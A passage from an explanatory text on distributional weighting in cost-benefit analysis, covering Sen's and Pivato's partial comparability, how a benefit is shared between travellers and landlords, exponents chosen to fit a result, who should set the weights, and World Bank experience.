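Under Sen's approach, which he called partial comparability, each person's weight can vary within limits. One policy ranks above another only if its weighted total is higher for every permitted set of weights. If the limits allow only one set, the method ranks every pair of policies. If they allow any positive weights, it ranks one policy above another only when somebody gains and nobody loses, which is the Pareto rule. Most of the useful cases lie between these extremes.

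Suppose everyone agrees that η is between 1 and 1.5. The policy with three income groups has a total of +£15 at one end of this range and −£26 at the other, so agreeing on the range doesn't settle whether the policy is a net gain or a net loss. If the poorest households' loss were £10 smaller, the total would be positive throughout the range, and if it were £10 larger, the total would be negative throughout.

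| Loss to each of the poorest households | Total at η = 1 | Total at η = 1.5 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| £20 | +£35 | +£2 | Passes |
| £30 | +£15 | −£26 | None |
| £40 | −£5 | −£54 | Fails |

An analyst who can't reach a verdict on the original policy may still be able to say how to improve it. Suppose officials redesign it so that the poorest households lose £20 instead of £30 and the richest gain £80 instead of £110. The new total runs from +£20 at η = 1 to −£8 at η = 1.5, so the analyst still can't say whether to adopt the policy. But the new version has a higher total than the old one at every η in the range, by £5 at η = 1 and £18 at η = 1.5, although its unweighted total is £20 lower. This improvement shows only when both versions are compared at the same η, so a reader who saw just the two overlapping ranges would miss it.

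The choice of range is also a judgement. The policy fails at every value in Acland and Greenberg's range of 1.2 to 2. A narrower range is more likely to give a clear verdict, so an analyst who wants one has a reason to narrow the range. She should therefore choose the range from the evidence before she calculates any totals.

### Approximate comparisons

Sen's method varies the weights on people's gains. Pivato (2009), in *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, instead starts from a ranking, without numbers, of what he calls psychophysical states. Each state combines a mind, with its tastes and beliefs, and physical circumstances such as health and wealth. The ranking must agree with each person's own preferences about her circumstances. It must also place, for any state one person could be in, some state of another person, perhaps an extreme one, at least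 as high, and some state at least as low. The ranking may leave other pairs undecided.

In Pivato's example, Zara and her family are safe and healthy, while Juan and his family are suffering in a concentration camp. Zara is better off on any plausible view of welfare. If both families were comfortable, the ranking might not determine who was better off. Pivato shows that even very weak assumptions of this kind can eliminate many of the options that the Pareto rule leaves open. He argues that they are enough to decide whether to spend public money on disaster relief, or whether to quarantine a few people to protect millions from a plague.

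He also points out that people make similar comparisons within their own lives. Someone deciding whether to start psychotherapy, or whether to take an addictive drug, is choosing between future selves with different tastes. If she can compare those minds, he thinks she can plausibly compare some other people's. The analogy is limited because she can remember her own past feelings but not a stranger's.

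Approximate comparisons don't help much with the three-group policy, where the changes are less than 1% of anyone's income. But Pivato's work raises the question of how to report a missing verdict. The ranking may have a gap because we don't know how two people compare, or because there is no fact about how they compare. If we don't know, an analyst can assign probabilities to the possible values of η. If she thinks η is equally likely to be 1, 1.25 or 1.5, for example, the average total is about −£5, which is a weak reason to reject the policy. If there is no fact about which value in the range is correct, she has nothing to assign probabilities to and should report that there is no verdict on the policy.

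### Benefits weighted, taxes forgotten

One common error is to weight a policy's benefits and forget the people who pay for them. MHCLG shows how to avoid this error, using the example of a subsidy that cuts a social tenant's rent by £35 a week. About 16% of social tenants are in the poorest tenth of the population and 1% are in the richest tenth. Weighting each tenth with an exponent of 1.3 gives tenants an average weight of 1.75, so the subsidy is worth about £61 a week to them in weighted pounds. But taxpayers lose the £35, so the ministry subtracts £1 from each £1.75, which leaves a net gain of £26.25 a week.

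A reader can spot the error in the unweighted table. A subsidy of this kind only moves money, so the gains and losses should add up to zero before weighting. If they add up to +£35, the analyst has left out the taxpayers.

Subtracting exactly £1 also assumes that taxpayers have the median income. *Audit of Distributional Weight Analysis* (Ojeda-Cabral, Mackie and colleagues, 2023) describes the same assumption in the method of Britain's Department for Work and Pensions. If the money came from households with twice the median income, each pound they paid would count as 41p, and the net gain would be about £47. The reader should therefore ask which taxes pay for the policy.

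### When the landlord gets the benefit

Analysts can also weight a benefit by the wrong person's income. Suppose a faster bus route saves time for tenants in a poor district. More people then want to live there, and if nobody can build more homes, rents rise until they cancel out the tenants' gain. The landlords receive the whole benefit, but an analyst who weights it by the tenants' incomes will treat it as a gain to the poor.

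Researchers at the consultancy Systra and the University of Leeds studied this problem for the Department for Transport's *The role of distributional weights in transport appraisal* (2026). The department had drafted a formula for the weight on a traveller's benefit, which Batley (2026), in *Distribution Incidence Research*, examines:

weight = *p* × traveller's weight + (1 − *p*) × weight of the others who benefit

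Here *p* is the share of the benefit that the traveller keeps. The department assumed that it was 0.87 for leisure trips and 0.15 for business trips, and gave owners of land and capital a weight of 0.76. If the traveller has an income of £20,000, and so a weight of 2.46, a time saving worth £100 counts as follows:

| Who keeps the benefit | Weighted value of £100 |
|---|---|
| The traveller keeps all of it | £246 |
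| Leisure trip, with 87% kept by the traveller | £224 |
| Business trip, with 15% kept by the traveller | £102 |
| The landowner gets all of it | £76 |

How much travellers keep depends on how supply and demand respond. In Batley's model of cheaper commuting, employers get 95% of the benefit if the supply of labour responds strongly to pay, and 80% if it responds less. Employers then pass most of this on to customers through lower prices. In each case, the total benefit in money is the same whether the analyst measures it among travellers, in the labour market or in the market for goods. The analyst can therefore often ignore who ends up with the benefit in an unweighted analysis, but must account for it in a weighted one. Suppose the middle group's £20 gain in the three-group policy is a shorter journey, and their landlords, who belong to the richest group, raise rents by £20. The unweighted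 total is still £100, but the switching value of η falls from 1.19 to about 1.06.

The research team looked for shares the department could use in practice and found none. Batley considers this a significant obstacle to using weights in transport. Ojeda-Cabral and colleagues think leisure travellers probably keep their benefits, but are less sure about commuters, because rents depend on how easy it is to get to work.

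The department also proposed to assign weights by type of trip, such as short bus journeys, instead of by the traveller's income. Batley objects that this could backfire. Poorer people make shorter trips on average, so short trips would get a high weight, even when a scheme mainly helps people in a rich neighbourhood to make short trips. A reader should be suspicious of any weight that belongs to a bus or a distance instead of a household. (The department's standard values for travel time already average over incomes, so adding weights to them could also correct for income twice.)

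### An exponent chosen to fit the answer

It is hard to prove that someone chose η after seeing the result. An analyst who wants the three-group policy to pass can use 1.1, one who wants it to fail can use 1.3, and both can cite published support. Warning signs are a report that gives only one value of η, a value that differs from the official one without explanation, and a total barely on the convenient side of zero. The best protection is to fix η and the range for testing before anyone estimates the gains and losses, and to use the same values for every project.

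Pressure can shape an estimate. Banzhaf (2023), in *Distribution and Disputation*, recounts how US federal agencies tried to value outdoor recreation at proposed dams in the 1940s. The National Park Service assumed that the benefits equalled the cost of the recreation facilities. This annoyed the Bureau of Reclamation, which built dams and wanted its projects to look better. The Park Service then changed its assumption to twice the cost, although nobody had learned anything new about what visitors gained. Banzhaf suspects that the Park Service's director, who opposed one of the dams, chose an absurd formula because he expected economists to reject it.

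Analysts can also bias their results by weighting only some policies. MHCLG says weights are most relevant to policies that benefit people on low incomes relatively more. If analysts use weights only for those policies, the weights will nearly always improve the result. The three-group policy, which takes money from the poorest households, would keep its unweighted total of +£100. A department that uses weights for policies that help the poor should also use them for policies that hurt the poor.

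### Who should choose the weights

An agency must first decide whether to use weights at all. Layard and Glaister, in *Introduction*, argue that this depends on what the rest of government will do. An agency should allow for distribution in its own projects if it knows that nobody will redistribute cash to the poor, but not if it can ensure that someone will redistribute by a better method. In practice it may not know, or may decide that the question is outside its competence.

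If the agency does need weights, it could infer them from the government's past decisions, as the economist Burton Weisbrod proposed in 1968. Suppose a government chose a project worth £100 to poor households over an equally expensive one worth £150 to rich households. If it cared only about the size of the benefits and who received them, it acted as though a pound to the poor counted at least one and a half times as much as a pound to the rich. From enough such decisions, an economist can estimate a full set of weights without relying on her own moral views.

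Banzhaf describes two American studies from the same period that used different kinds of weights. Robert Haveman derived his from tax rates, which he treated as a sign of how Congress valued gains to different income groups. He found that more of the Army Corps of Engineers' water projects passed with these weights than without them. Myrick Freeman (not the Freeman of the British discount rate review) based his weights on a social welfare function he chose himself, and found that most of the Bureau of Reclamation's projects still failed.

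The objection to inferring weights from past decisions is that it is circular. New projects pass if they resemble projects politicians have already approved, so the analysis can't show that those politicians were wrong. If Congress approved dams to please powerful members, the inferred weights will reflect that. But past decisions are useful for checking consistency. A minister might want to know that one of her decisions implies a weight of 5 on the poorest households and another implies a weight of 0.5.

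A group at Harvard in the 1960s wanted elected politicians to decide how to weigh competing objectives. The political scientist Arthur Maass proposed that analysts show how much of one objective, such as national income, each project gave up for another, such as less inequality. The executive would propose a programme, the legislature would decide, and analysts would then use the legislature's choices to design better options. Maass's colleague Robert Dorfman said that the relative values of lives, species and jobs were outputs of democratic decisions, "not data to be fed into decision-making processes".

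Haveman, Freeman and others at Resources for the Future, a research institute, disagreed. They thought politicians could use a list of separate objectives to justify almost any project, and that a single total was harder to manipulate. The Harvard group replied that a single total encouraged manipulation, because officials who cared about other objectives would adjust the figures to get the result they wanted.

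Both sides had a point about manipulation, and it applies to ministers as well as analysts. A minister who picks a new exponent for each project can choose the one that gives the answer she wants. It is probably best for ministers to set one exponent for all departments in advance and defend it in public, while analysts report how each result would change at other values. This gives the moral choice to someone voters can remove. Banzhaf argues that analysts have no right to impose their ethics on everyone else by using their own social welfare function.

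### The World Bank's experience

The World Bank, which lends to developing countries, has already tried using weights. In the late 1960s and 1970s, economists developed detailed methods for judging investment projects in countries where taxes, quotas and other distortions made market prices misleading. Ian Little and James Mirrlees wrote one of the main guides. They replaced market prices with "shadow prices", estimates of what goods and labour were worth to the country. They also counted private income as worth less than government income, and gave private profits a low weight.

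In 1975 Lyn Squire and Herman van der Tak, two economists at the Bank, combined this approach with a similar one from the United Nations. Weiss explains that their method requires income weights only for what they called "social" analysis, which considers economic growth and income distribution as well as efficiency. Analysts could therefore avoid using the weights by leaving out the social analysis. According to Ojeda-Cabral and colleagues, the Bank's guidance included distributional weights at some point in the 1980s but no longer does.

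Little and Mirrlees (1990), in *Project Appraisal and Planning Twenty Years On*, reviewed the rise and decline of project appraisal at the World Bank. They emphasised the difficulty of using shadow prices and the institutions in which appraisers worked. Developing countries had invested heavily between 1974 and 1982, and much of the money seemed to have produced little or nothing.

They still defended most of their method. In a simple model, they found that a unit of government income was worth 20% to 40% more than a unit of private income received by someone with an average income. Private income received by richer people was worth less. They acknowledged that this last step depended on a judgement about how much income is worth to rich and poor people, and that some of their ways of estimating shadow prices were "essentially intuitive".

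Little and Mirrlees were more worried about incentives. The Bank's appraisers could expect their superiors to judge them by how many "good" projects they found compared with their colleagues. A weight gives such an appraiser another number to adjust. They nevertheless thought that appraisal was worth paying for, even when the future was very uncertain. Their rule of thumb was that catching some of the errors was worth at least 2% of the average project's net value. But they warned against making the process too complex.

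British transport officials now face a similar problem. Batley recommends weights based on travellers' incomes, but his team found only a few British transport models that separate travellers by income. An analyst who has to build a new model before applying a weight may well leave the weight out.

### Can an analysis with value judgements be objective?

Some people call an analysis objective only if it contains no value judgements, and conclude that analysts should report only unweighted facts. The economist Wesley Mitchell took this view when he founded America's National Bureau of Economic Research in 1920. As Banzhaf explains, Mitchell wanted incomes to be more equal, but he barred the bureau from making policy recommendations. He thought economists should supply facts and voters decide what to do with them. Ojeda-Cabral and colleagues report that a group of Dutch officials took a similar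 view of cost-benefit analysis and favoured showing a project's effects on each income group, if distribution matters, without applying weights.

Giving people only a table of gains and losses may help to protect public trust. Banzhaf points out that if experts say science requires a policy, people who think the policy is wrong may conclude that they must be against science. If an analyst gives them only the table, they can reject the policy without rejecting her figures.

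But even an unweighted table contains value judgements. In one of Banzhaf's examples, two safety policies, C and D, each save 150 lives. People's willingness to pay implies a value per life of $8 million among the rich and $4 million among the poor. The analyst values every life at the average, $6 million, as governments often do.

| | Net gain at $6 million per life | Net gain at each group's own value |
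|---|---|---|
| Policy C, poor | $200 million | $0 |
| Policy C, rich | $50 million | $150 million |
| Policy D, poor | $200 million | $100 million |
| Policy D, rich | $0 | $200 million |

In the first column, C is better for the rich and equally good for the poor, so no weights could make D the better choice. But both groups would prefer D. The poor pay $300 million more under C for 50 extra lives saved, which they value at only $200 million. The analyst made a moral choice when she gave every life the same price. That choice decided the ranking, but a reader who saw only the first column would not know this.

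Others call a figure objective if anyone can measure it and get the same answer. This is useful, but it can lead analysts to measure the wrong thing. When the National Park Service asked ten experts how to value recreation, nine said that it couldn't be done. One of the Service's economists concluded that the enjoyment of a park was "a psychic value" and recommended counting visitors' spending instead. Spending on things like petrol and food is easy to verify, but it doesn't measure how much the park is worth to visitors.

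An analysis can also be objective in the sense of being open, consistent and checkable. The Swedish economist Gunnar Myrdal argued that social scientists can't keep values out of their work and should state them openly as premises. The philosopher Anna Alexandrova makes a related proposal for research on well-being. She calls a statement such as "this policy raises well-being" a mixed claim, because it reports a fact but depends on a view about what is good for people. She thinks researchers should identify such views, check whether they are controversial, and discuss them with the people they affect.

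People can also use evidence to argue about values. Banzhaf cites Sen's observation that some value judgements depend on facts. For example, someone who thinks this year's rise in national income is good might change her mind if she learned that it all went to the richest households.

MHCLG publishes the incomes and the formula behind its weights, so readers can check them. A footnote calculates the weight for the richest tenth from a median income of £514 a week, while the main table uses £547. Readers can redo the calculation to find the mistake and confirm that the table's weight of 0.31 is correct, whether or not they agree with the exponent of 1.3.

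Being open and consistent doesn't make a value judgement right, as Robbins's Brahmin shows. But if the Brahmin published his ratio of ten to one, readers would know exactly what they were rejecting. Alexandrova's advice would also require him to discuss the ratio with the untouchables.

Those who prefer unweighted facts could reply that few people read past the first number, so a weighted total will influence readers however carefully the analyst explains it. An unweighted total would influence them in the same way. A simple precaution is to print the table of gains and losses above both totals.
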